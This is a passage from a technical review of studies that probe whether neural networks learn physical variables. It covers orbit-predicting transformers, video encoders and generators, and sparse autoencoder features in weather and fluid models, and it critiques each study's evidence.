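Also in February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, varied how the network was trained. They began with the bins. Each bin starts out as a random vector, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear readout of position from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86. In simpler experiments with one-dimensional oscillations, the unexplained share of the variance followed

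1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal breaker because the force depends on distance. This seems too strong, since the score measures only the vectors that enter the network. A network that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 must handle positions more precisely in later layers.

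Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had found that these worked less well, and at first Liu and colleagues also saw small errors build up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the predictions much more stable. With well-chosen noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every amount of data tested.

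Even then, the network did not compute forces precisely. That changed when Liu and colleagues shortened the context, the number of past positions the network can use. There are two ways to predict an orbit. A force-based solution computes the acceleration a from the current position and steps forward with

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the position vector. This needs only two past positions. An ellipse-based solution fits an ellipse to all the past positions and continues along it, without computing a force. To tell which one a network had learned, Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes for the force and for the ellipse's parameters, namely the lengths of its axes and a vector that gives its direction and elongation. They report the best score from any layer:

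| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Contexts between these two gave intermediate results. Shorter contexts made force easier to read from the network but made long-range predictions worse. Liu and colleagues attribute the better predictions with longer contexts to the ellipse's robustness to noise. Suppose two positions, 0.2 time units apart, each have an error of 0.01. The velocity calculated from them has an error of about 0.07, or 7% for a planet moving at speed 1. An ellipse fitted to a hundred positions averages out much of this error.

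These probe scores show which quantities are easy to read from a network, but not how the network makes its predictions. In this data set, every star has the same mass, so a planet's position and velocity determine its whole ellipse, and its position alone determines the force per unit mass. Both networks could therefore hold the same information in different forms. Liu and colleagues did not alter a network's internal representation of the force or the ellipse to test whether its forecast changed to match.

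The score of 0.999 may also be partly automatic. Rearranging the formula gives

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)]/Δt².

For a circular orbit with radius 1 and speed 1, sampled every 0.2 time units, the x-coordinates of three successive positions are 0.980, 1 and 0.980. The formula gives an x-acceleration of −0.997, close to the true value of −1. A linear probe can therefore recover the force by subtraction if the hidden state contains the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next. A network with a long context may be less likely to keep the previous position in a form the probe can read.

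The recipe would need changes to work on the original data, where star masses vary tenfold. Two positions give a planet's velocity, but the same position and velocity lead to different orbits around a light star and a heavy one. The network would need at least three positions to tell the two cases apart.

### Where the studies conflict

Vafa and colleagues measured what the network learns from a few new labels, while Internò and colleagues measured what a linear probe can read from the network before any further training. Both results can be correct. Vafa and colleagues note that many quantities may be readable from a network, and that probing doesn't reveal which of them the network uses. A frozen probe with a correlation of 0.91 therefore doesn't refute their claim about how the network extrapolates. However, a poor result from their fine-tuning method doesn't show that the information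 was missing beforehand, because the labels or the learning rate can also cause a poor result.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest why force could be readable from a network that does not use it to predict orbits. In their long-context network, the R² for force was about 0.9, even though the ellipse parameters fitted much better. The transformer in the original study also had a long context, and the frozen probe's R² of at most 0.83 is no higher than one would expect from an ellipse-based network. Also probing that transformer for ellipse parameters would help to show whether it predicts orbits from force or from an ellipse.

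The studies disagree about the cause of the failure. Internò and colleagues think the network had learned the physics and fine-tuning overwrote it. Liu and colleagues think a long context leads the network to represent ellipses instead of forces. The second explanation has better support, because Liu and colleagues changed the context and found that the representation changed too, but they showed this only for single planets around identical stars. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu adds that several world models can do equally well when the only task is to predict orbits. More varied tasks, including chaotic motion that no ellipse fits, should favour a force-based solution.

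Some later work builds physics into training instead of looking for it afterwards. The graph network that recovered Newton's law from real orbits had already done this through its architecture. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues that variables and mechanisms should form during training, but leaves open whether larger models and more data would eventually produce them anyway. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), planetary models still predict positions token by token, but they must also output the force, orbital energy and angular momentum from their hidden states. Errors in these extra outputs change the weights of the whole network.

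## Locating speed, direction and position inside video models

Unlike the orbit transformer, which received positions and predicted positions, a video model receives only pixels. A large one turns each clip into thousands of vectors at each of dozens of layers, so a probe's score depends on which layer and vectors the researcher chooses.

### Layers and tokens

A video transformer divides a clip into small blocks, each covering a patch of the image over a few frames, and represents each block as a vector called a token. Each layer updates every token, partly through attention, which brings in information from other tokens. Researchers fit a separate probe to the output of each layer. A sudden rise in the probes' scores shows where a variable becomes easy to read, although earlier layers may contain the same information in a form that the probe cannot use.

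Most probes take a single vector as input, so researchers average the tokens over either the whole frame or one object's location. Suppose one coordinate of the tokens on a ball encodes the strength of gravity, with variance 1 across clips, plus noise with variance 0.1. Averaging over the ball gives an R² of 1/1.1 = 0.91. If the ball covers 1% of the frame, gravity has a weight of only 0.01 in the whole-frame average. If the rest of the scene shifts that average by about 0.03 from clip to clip, R² falls to 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.0009) = 0.1. A probe can use other coordinates to cancel some of the background, but it needs enough clips to learn how.

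### A jump at one third of the depth

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues probed the video encoders V-JEPA 2, which is a JEPA, and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in masked pixels. The main probes took the average of all tokens as input. One task was to tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys, a set of simulated clips that pairs each impossible clip with a matching possible one. In the impossible clips, an object may vanish, change shape or leave its path.

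In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near chance (50%) in the early layers and jumped to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network. It was highest in the middle third and declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 had a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not reliably have one. Probes that detected shuffled frames improved at the same depth, while probes for counting objects or classifying images did not.

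The team then simulated a single ball moving in a straight line, filmed from above. Probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the first layers, but could read its direction only from one third of the way through the network. In the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, direction abruptly became readable from individual tokens between layers 7 and 8. From about that depth, a probe fitted on one half of the frame also worked on the other half. Earlier layers contain signals about direction, but these depend on where the ball is in the frame.

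The study doesn't report results for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the early speed result comes from training. A faster ball changes more of the picture, and layers with random weights might already make that readable. The direction result is also weaker in busier scenes. On CLEVRER, a dataset of clips with several moving objects, velocity became easier to read at the same depth, but R² reached only about 0.2 when averaged over objects of the same shape.

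Accuracy on impossible events depends heavily on which clips are used. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) used IntPhys2, a harder successor to IntPhys. Linear probes reached 57.9% on the largest V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% on the largest VideoMAE-v2, while simple pixel statistics reached 50.0%.

The jump is not universal either. When Alam (2026) probed a small VideoMAE on the original IntPhys in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, accuracy was 69.8% at the first layer and 70.1% at the best layer.

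### Many probe directions for one angle

To measure how widely the model spreads a variable, Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe, removed the directions it used from the hidden state, and repeated this on the remainder until the probes failed. A probe for motion direction predicts the sine and cosine of the angle, so it uses two directions of the hidden state. About a third of the way through the model, it took roughly 40 to 50 probes, or 80 to 100 of the 1,024 dimensions, before the R² for motion direction fell below 0.3. Near the output, it took up to 80 probes.

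They then tried to overwrite the ball's direction at layer 8. Editing the hidden state along a single probe left the decoded angle more than 80° from the target on average, about as far as with no edit. Editing it along all the probes brought the error below 0.5°. In a stricter test, which decoded the angle with a new probe fitted to other clips, editing along 20 probes reduced the error from 82.9° to 11.9°. These tests measure only what a probe decodes from the edited state, not whether V-JEPA 2's own predictions change, so they do not establish that direction is steerable.

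Repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction can overstate how many directions the network uses to store a variable. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, h₁ = v + n and h₂ = n, where v has variance 1 and n is independent noise with variance 0.1. The first probe recovers v exactly as h₁ − h₂. Removing that direction leaves h₁ + h₂ = v + 2n, from which a second probe recovers v with an R² of 1/1.4 = 0.71. The procedure counts two directions, although v enters only h₁. An edit along the first probe's direction doesn't change the second probe's output, but adding to h₁ alone changes both outputs.

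Many units in the network respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and their preferred directions cover the full circle, as in the visual cortex of primates. This does not imply a high-dimensional code. If every unit's response is a cosine centred on its preferred direction, all the responses depend on just two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the direction of motion. There is better evidence that the network spreads direction across many dimensions: when the team edited the hidden state within the circle traced by these two numbers, the decoded direction hardly changed.

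The number of directions also varies between studies. Joseph and colleagues needed about 20 to account for the whole distinction between possible and impossible events. Alam, who had only 216 clips for fitting, needed two or three on the smaller model.

### Removing local attention

Around one third of the depth, some of V-JEPA 2's attention heads, the units that carry out attention, begin to draw mainly on tokens close by in space and time. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention to nearby tokens in these layers and measured what probes could still read:

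| Attention blocked | R² for direction | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of the above | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

Blocking either kind of local attention alone barely affects direction, but blocking both nearly destroys it. The network can apparently compute direction using either kind. Image classification hardly changes, so the damage does not extend to everything the network does.

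The team concludes that direction and the detection of impossible events rely on the same local processing. The table supports this only in part. Blocking three time steps reduces detection to chance but leaves direction at 0.83, while the combined block harms direction far more than detection. The two abilities may share some attention heads, but either can be badly impaired while the other stays largely intact.

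### Do the encoders work like a physics engine?

A physics engine, such as the one in a video game, keeps a short list of variables for each object and uses the same list for every task. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoders instead use distributed representations, and they argue that these representations are specific to each task.

That argument rested on how much the probe directions for motion overlap with those for impossible events. At layer 8, the probes for motion direction span 136 of the 1,024 dimensions when fitting continues until R² falls below 0.1. A random subspace of that size would capture 136/1,024 = 13.3% of the subspace for impossible events, close to the measured 12.9%. The team concluded that the model does not reuse motion direction to judge whether an event is possible.

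A model that did reuse direction could give the same result. Each impossible clip has a possible twin, so an object's direction is almost useless for predicting the label. A reversal is impossible because the direction changes midway for no reason. A probe for impossible events would therefore pick up a signal of that change rather than the direction itself.

The team also argues that a physics engine would derive acceleration from velocity, whereas the encoders make both readable at the same stage. But in the acceleration clips, the ball starts at rest and accelerates at a constant rate, so its average speed is half its acceleration times the clip's length. A probe for acceleration could therefore be picking up average speed, rescaled.

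The model also differs from a physics engine in that direction becomes readable from patches all over the frame, not only those on the ball. But the scene has only one ball, so the model doesn't need to track which object a direction belongs to.

The experiments make it unlikely that a user could find the ball's direction in one or two coordinates of the encoder and edit it there. They are much weaker evidence about whether the model computes with physical variables. They also cover only the encoder, which receives the whole clip. V-JEPA 2 uses a separate predictor to predict missing parts of a clip, and any engine-like calculation could happen there.

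### Probing models that generate video

A video diffusion model compresses a clip into a smaller grid of numbers and learns to remove random noise from that grid. To generate a video, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Most current models do this with a transformer. A probe's score can therefore depend on the noise level, the layer and the choice of tokens.

Probing also requires clips with known physics, which the model did not generate. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) obtained hidden states for such clips by running generation backwards, from the clip to noise. They tested small versions of Wan, CogVideoX and LTX, and averaged the hidden states across all tokens. On IntPhys and a similar benchmark, probes distinguished possible from impossible clips with an average accuracy of 81% for Wan and 71% for V-JEPA 2 Large. Probes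 on the compressed clips scored 50%, so the transformer itself had made the difference detectable. On IntPhys2, all the models scored between about 55% and 68%.

Esmati and colleagues consider the depth at which they find the signal to be consistent with the jump in V-JEPA 2. But their best layers were 22 of 30 in Wan, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX, all closer to two thirds of the way through the model than to one third.

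Probes also predicted numerical quantities in simple two-dimensional animations of a ball in flight. At the best layer, R² was at least 0.99 for the ball's starting position in all three models. For its starting velocity, R² was 0.88 in Wan and at least 0.99 in the other two.

To find which layers matter for generation, the team added noise to one layer at a time, generated a video, and used a probe to judge whether the result looked physically possible. In Wan, noise did the most harm in layers 0 to 8, far from the layer where the probes worked best, so the layer that is easiest to probe need not be the one that most affects the video. This result doesn't show where the model represents physics, because noise in an early layer passes through all the later ones and can spoil the video in many ways. The probe may also rate any spoiled video as less physically possible.

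Jain and Wu probed Wan 2.2, a 5-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 realistic simulated clips of falling, bouncing and colliding objects. They added noise directly to each compressed clip and averaged the tokens of one object in one time slot of about four frames. The average R² was 0.71 for position but near or below zero for other quantities, including 0.02 for orientation, −0.10 for angular velocity and −14.96 for velocity. Position was readable from the first layer, with no jump at one third of the model's depth.

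They then tested whether Wan uses position by removing the directions that position probes relied on, 34 of 3,072 on average. Wan's denoising error rose by 0.602. Removing the same number of random directions raised it by only 0.012, and removing other directions with the same total variance raised it by 0.023. The model clearly depends on the position probes' directions, but these may carry more than the object's position. They were removed from every token, including the background, and may also encode where each patch belongs in the frame.

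### Speed and gravity at the object's location

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, tested larger models on simpler scenes. They simulated 200 clips each of a ball rolling, two balls colliding, and a ball flying under gravity whose strength varied from clip to clip. Heavier balls were larger, since otherwise no probe could have determined momentum from the video. They added noise to the clips and compared the average over all tokens with the average over a disk around the object, which covers 1–2% of the tokens. These are the R² values at equal strengths of signal and noise:

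| Quantity | Wan 2.1, whole frame | Wan 2.1, on object | CogVideoX-1.5, on object | Open-Sora 2.0, on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Direction (x component) | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gravity | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Angle between two paths | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Averaging has the largest effect for gravity, much as in the example of the ball that covers 1% of the frame. Total momentum, which is a property of the whole scene, is easier to read from the whole frame.

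Running the same probes on the noisy input shows how much the transformer adds. For speed in Wan, the probe already scores 0.84 on the input, so the transformer adds only 0.14. For gravity it adds 0.65, which is the more impressive result.

The disk may leak some information about the object's motion, because it follows the object's true path, supplied by the simulator, and a token can carry traces of its place in the frame. This would matter most at the highest noise level, where the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal and the probes still recover speed and direction. A second disk, which followed a mirror image of the path and did not touch the object, also retained some information about direction. Testing an untrained network with the same disks would show how large the leak is, but the study does not include this test. The leak probably doesn't explain all of the gravity result,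 because tokens from a single time slot, where the disk reveals only one position, still gave an R² of 0.41 to 0.81.

Probes fitted on one scene often failed on another with a different background, object or camera angle, with a median R² of 0.16. Their predictions still had a median correlation of 0.90 with the true values, so most of the error was in scale and offset. Correcting both using ten clips from the new scene raised the median R² to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only to 0.30 for Open-Sora.

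Kneifl and colleagues also tried to reverse a rolling ball. They took 52 random starting points from which each model generated a ball rolling left, and pushed the hidden state towards "right" during the first quarter of the generation steps. The ball then rolled right in 45% of videos for Wan, 35% for CogVideoX and 31% for Open-Sora. Asking for a ball that rolls right in the text prompt worked in 30%, 2% and 4% of videos, respectively. The hidden-state method needed a separate push direction for every token, because pushing all tokens the same way spoiled the video before the ball turned around.

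The models' output therefore depends on these directions, but the control is crude. When the team pushed towards "left", which should have changed nothing, the ball still clearly rolled left in only 77%, 50% and 33% of the videos. The push often damages the motion, so direction does not meet the stricter standard for being steerable.

### Why the velocity scores disagree

All three studies probed a version of Wan. Velocity was easy to read in two of them and apparently absent in the third.

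| | Esmati and colleagues | Jain and Wu | Kneifl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of Wan | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.2, 5 billion | 2.1, 14 billion |
| Scenes | One ball in a 2D animation | One to four objects in realistic rooms | One or two balls on a plain background |
| Noise | Generation run backwards | Added, five levels | Added, six levels |
| Tokens averaged | All | One object, one time slot | Disk on the object, or all |
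| Reported score | Best layer | Average over layers and noise levels | Average over layers at one noise level |
| Velocity, R² | 0.88 | −14.96 | 0.98 (speed), 0.99 (direction) |

The choice of tokens does not explain the gap. Jain and Wu averaged over the object, which should help, and the other two studies got good scores even from the whole frame. Noise level does not explain it either, since Jain and Wu's best linear score across 150 combinations of layer and noise level was still −1.50. Changes in velocity during a clip are not enough alone to explain it, because in the collisions that Kneifl and colleagues simulated, each ball's speed at each moment could be read from Wan with an R² of 0.95. Wan 2.2 could differ from the other versions, although velocity is readable in both a smaller and a larger one.

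Part of the explanation is probably how Jain and Wu fitted the linear probe. A score of −14.96 means its squared errors were about 16 times those of always guessing the mean. A linear probe can match the mean by setting its weights to zero, so such a low score suggests a bad fit more than missing information. Jain and Wu trained the probe by gradient descent and list no penalty on large weights, whereas Kneifl and colleagues used ridge regression with standardized inputs. But a bad linear fit can't be the full explanation, because a small neural network averaged only −0.01 and reached 0.28 at best.

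The choice of coordinates probably also affects the results. Jain and Wu measured velocity along the fixed axes of each simulated room, but the camera angle differs between clips. An object that crosses the screen from left to right may be moving along the room's x-axis in one clip and against it in another. If u is the velocity across the screen and φ the camera angle, this motion contributes u cos φ to the velocity along the room's x-axis. A linear probe cannot multiply two variables, so if u averages zero and all camera angles are equally common, its best R² for this term is 0, even if the hidden state contains both u and φ exactly. Vertical velocity does not have this problem, but Jain and Wu do not report it separately. In the simpler scenes, each probe was fitted to clips with the same camera position. When Kneifl and colleagues moved the camera, Wan's R² for speed was 0.91 with a newly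 fitted probe but 0.54 with the old one, even after correction for scale and offset.

Position is also in room coordinates, yet it scored 0.71. The objects rest on or fall towards a few surfaces in eight rooms, so recognizing the room may narrow down where they are, but it gives no information about how fast they move.

The difference in scores is therefore weak evidence that Wan represents position but not velocity. Fitting a ridge regression to velocity in screen coordinates on Jain and Wu's clips would test this. Even a high score would not show that Wan generates correct motion, because the probes use its hidden states for simulated clips in which the motion is already physically correct.

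## Finding variables without labels in weather and fluid models

A probe can find only quantities that the researcher thinks to look for and has labels for. A sparse autoencoder breaks hidden states down into many features without labels or a target quantity, and the researcher then works out what each feature corresponds to, if anything. *Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders this way, to discover unknown concepts.

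### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and describes each hidden state as a sum of multiples of only a few of them. Each direction is a feature, and its multiplier is the feature's activation. For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it also equals 5 times the third, which needs only one feature. The dictionary can have many more features than the hidden state has numbers, because only a few are active at a time.

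MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied this method to GraphCast, a global weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 nodes, and each of its 16 main layers updates a hidden state of 512 numbers at every node. They ran it on 40 years of ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a conventional model, and collected 2.39 billion hidden states from layer 8. Their main sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state v as

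v ≈ α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆ + b,

where the w's are directions of length 1, the α's are their activations and b is a constant vector. An encoder computes the activations from v, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between v and its approximation, plus a small term that revives features that have stopped being active. Many other sparse autoencoders penalize the sum of the activations instead of fixing how many can be active.

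A sparse autoencoder's training objective does not refer to physics, and a low reconstruction error does not show that it has learned the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on synthetic hidden states, each made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The design used for GraphCast recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. On real language models, sparse autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the learned features match the network's own variables.

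The dictionary also depends on the random starting point. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two training runs share some features, but each also learns some with no close match in the other. Many of these unmatched features are also interpretable.

### Matching features to physics

Researchers can compare a feature's map with weather maps by eye, correlate its activation with a known quantity, or check whether it is active where a labeled event occurs. The usual score for labeled events is F1, which is twice the number of nodes the feature and the event share, divided by the sum of their node counts. If a feature is active at 60 nodes, a cyclone covers 40, and they share 25, F1 is 50/100 = 0.5.

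Searching thousands of features produces good matches by chance. Over 100 independent time steps, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically around 0.1 in magnitude, but the best of 4,096 unrelated features will reach about 0.35. Chance matches are stronger in real weather data, because successive time steps resemble each other and many quantities follow the seasons.

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, use a stricter test for GraphCast's features. They measure how unusual quantities such as humidity, vorticity and rising air are where a feature is active, then repeat the measurement after rotating the feature relative to the weather by 127 different amounts of longitude. Rotation keeps a tropical feature in the tropics, so a match with humidity that arises only because tropical air is humid also appears in the rotated versions. They label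 a feature only if its match clearly beats those versions, after correcting for the number of features tested. On data with no true matches, the procedure still labeled 2.7% of features, which would be about 110 in a dictionary of 4,096. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes another way to limit the share of false discoveries.

### The tropical cyclone feature in GraphCast

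MacMillan and Ouellette found features in GraphCast that follow the daily cycle, the seasons, the tropical rain belt and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. Two features track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. GraphCast may be inferring this hidden variable, but the evidence is only a correlation, and a feature for cold polar air would follow a similar yearly cycle. A sparse autoencoder trained on an untrained GraphCast also found daily and seasonal features, because the weather data contain these cycles. Most of the untrained network's features marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's features looked more like weather.

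The best evidence concerns tropical cyclones. Using a data set of cyclones that people had outlined on weather maps, MacMillan and Ouellette found one feature, number 3243, with an F1 of 0.48. Cyclones cover only about one node in 10,000, so a feature active everywhere would score 0.0002. Picking the best of 4,096 features cannot explain a score as high as the one they found.

For cyclones, the best single number in the hidden state had an F1 of 0.01, which the researchers describe as essentially random. That description understates the result, because a number that picked out every cyclone node and 2% of all other nodes would also score 0.01. They also did not fit a linear probe to all 512 numbers, so the comparison does not show that cyclones are hard to find without a sparse autoencoder. For atmospheric rivers, the best single number reached 0.30, and nearly all the sparse autoencoders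 did better. None of the autoencoders found a good feature for atmospheric blocking, in which a high-pressure system stays in place for days; the best F1 was 0.1.

MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the cyclone feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. At every six-hour step for ten days, they multiplied the feature's activation in layer 8 by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged, including the part that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Raising the activation produced stronger winds and lower central pressure, while lowering it weakened the storm. The storm kept roughly the same path and still died out over land, except at the highest multiplier, where it grew without limit.

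They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physical laws. Around a cyclone, the pressure gradient has to balance the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

g dZ/dr = v²/r + fv,

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the centre, v the wind speed around it, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number that depends on latitude. For a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre, a wind 10% stronger needs a gradient about 20% steeper. Winds and pressures in the moderately altered storms changed together in this way, and the forecasts also largely conserved mass.

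This is a much stronger result than a correlation, but the balance may be weak evidence about the feature. GraphCast was trained on balanced weather, so its later layers may restore the balance after almost any disturbance, a possibility that MacMillan and Ouellette raise. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. They turned the hidden states of GraphCast and two other models back into weather maps at different depths, and found that small-scale patterns became more balanced with each block of layers.

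### Adding control features

The Ida experiment had no control feature, but Gu and Last included some in a study of seven rapidly strengthening cyclones. They tested one feature associated with convection and another associated with low-level vorticity. Resetting these to the levels they usually have on storm-free days reduced the fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 and 3.0 hPa, respectively. Resetting control features that are active about as often worldwide changed it by less than 0.1 hPa. However, inside the storms the controls were only about 2% as active as the two tested features, so resetting them could hardly have had an effect. A fairer control would be strongly active in the storm but unrelated to its strength.

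GraphCast tends to predict too little strengthening. Amplifying the convection feature reduced each storm's error in central pressure by between 2% and 75%, with a median reduction of 51%. But these reductions used the best amplification for each storm, chosen in hindsight. When the amplification was chosen using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unmodified forecast. The vorticity feature did better, with a median error of 2.5 hPa, but adding the average error of the other six storms to the forecast gave a slightly lower 2.3 hPa.

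Gu and Last also found that a feature can affect the forecast without having a physical meaning. Some features are active at the same mesh nodes whatever the weather, probably because GraphCast's mesh gives some nodes more and longer connections than others. Removing one of these features raised the error in two-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 19%. Removing a feature with similar coverage that was not tied to the mesh had almost no effect. Keeping only physically labeled features would therefore miss some of those the forecast depends on most.

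### Position, intensity and pressure

A cyclone feature could track where a storm is, how strong it is, or both. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, compared GraphCast's features with 205 cyclones at 2,115 time steps in 2018 and 2019. They used three measures:

| Attribute | Measure | Median for the best position feature |
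|---|---|---|
| Position | F1 between the feature's active nodes and the area of strong wind | 0.51 |
| Pressure structure | Rank correlation between activation and low pressure around the storm | 0.64 |
| Intensity | Feature's peak activation minus the storm's pressure drop, each scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.18 |

The position score is close to the earlier 0.48, even though it comes from a newly trained sparse autoencoder and different labels. The intensity result is much weaker, since a feature that was never active would typically be off by 0.25. The measure is also a poor test of whether the feature follows intensity, because it could score a feature with a constant, average activation above one that tracked storm strength perfectly but on a different scale. A rank correlation across storms would be a better test.

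Liu and colleagues also calculated how many features share the information about each attribute, using a formula that gives N if N features match equally well. The result was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity. The intensity figure probably reflects the lenient measure more than how GraphCast represents intensity.

They trained five sparse autoencoders for each of the 16 layers. In layer 8, the best position score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and its lead over the next feature ranged from 0.03 to 0.31. The table reports the run with the highest score and the largest lead, so its single dominant cyclone feature is not typical. In every run, however, the feature that best matched position also correlated positively with the pressure pattern at every layer.

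From about the middle of the network onward, the best position features matched the storm's position six hours later better than its current position. The same was true for pressure structure. We would expect this pattern if the model gradually turns the current weather into a forecast, and it is hard to explain by chance. Liu and colleagues note that all these results show that the features correspond to physical quantities, not that GraphCast uses them.

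### Enstrophy features in Walrus

Results for fluids are less clear. Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 19 kinds of simulation, from plasmas to ordinary fluids. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on Walrus's middle block. They tested it on two-dimensional shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and form eddies. To find features worth examining, they summed each feature's activation over the whole flow and correlated the sum with enstrophy over time.

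The best feature had a correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. When the enstrophy values were shuffled in time, the 99th percentile of the correlations was 0.30, and 6% or 10% of the real features exceeded this (the paper gives both figures). Either figure amounts to well over a thousand features, so enstrophy hardly narrows the search. The shuffling test is also too easy to pass, because shuffling removes the gradual drift that enstrophy may share with many features. Removing the effect of elapsed time first, as in Modgil's probes, would be a stricter test.

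The maps were also inconsistent. At time step 15, one feature picked out the same columns of fluid in two simulations with different viscosities, but later it did not. The early match may only reflect similar starting patterns. Other features followed one side of a channel for a while and then faded. In a third simulation, even the top features had no clear pattern.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that the features do not correspond clearly to familiar physical quantities, but they cannot tell whether this is due to Walrus or to their method. Their ranking uses only the total activation, so it doesn't measure whether a feature is active where the eddies are. Comparing maps of activation and enstrophy at each time step, as Liu and colleagues did with pressure, would be more informative. Even if the maps matched well, the same test would be needed on an untrained network, since enstrophy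 was fairly easy to read from Modgil's untrained network.

### Networks trained on a known equation

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studied physics-informed neural networks, which take a position x and a time t as input and output the solution of an equation at that point. Their training penalizes violations of the equation and of the starting and boundary conditions, so they need no simulated data. The team trained networks on six problems, including heat flow and waves, and compared sparse autoencoder features with quantities calculated from independent solutions.

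The highest correlation for each problem ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. The 0.95 was between one feature and x − 30t, in a network that was supposed to model a wave moving at speed 30, whose height depends only on x − 30t. The network's solution had an error of 95%. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned the right invariant but failed to solve the equation. A simpler explanation is that the feature mostly tracked time, which is an input. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, time accounts for 99.6% of the variance of x − 30t, so a feature that tracked only time would have a correlation of 0.998 in absolute value.

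The team also removed features from the last hidden layer and measured where the output changed. The network's output is a linear function of that layer, so removing a feature changes any single output at each point by the feature's activation times a constant. The change has to occur where the feature is active, so this test adds no evidence beyond the activation map.

Removing features had more concentrated effects than removing principal components, the directions along which the hidden state varies most. On average, 80% of the effect fell within 32% of the domain, compared with 59% for principal components. But the effects of removing the features that best matched physical quantities were no more concentrated than those of removing control features with similar average activation. Patil and colleagues report a mean difference of +0.032 and treat positive values as favourable for localized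 quantities, but by their definition a positive value means that the effects were less concentrated for the matched features than for the controls.

### Why some matches are more convincing

The highest scores do not come from the most convincing studies:

| | GraphCast | Walrus | Equation-trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a hidden state | 512 | 2,816 | 128 |
| Features in the dictionary | 4,096 | 22,528 | 512 |
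| Typically active at once | 32 | 32 | 77–141 |
| Compared with | Labeled cyclones | Total enstrophy | Fields from a known solution |
| Best match | F1 of 0.48–0.51 | Correlation of 0.85 | Correlation of 0.95 |

Cyclones are compact and rare, and people can outline them without using the network, so a feature would almost never reach an F1 of 0.5 by chance. Enstrophy and time, by contrast, vary smoothly, and many unrelated features vary with them. GraphCast's sparse autoencoder failed on atmospheric blocking, even though blocking is also a named phenomenon. Blocking covers a large region and lasts for days, whereas the autoencoder describes one node at one time.

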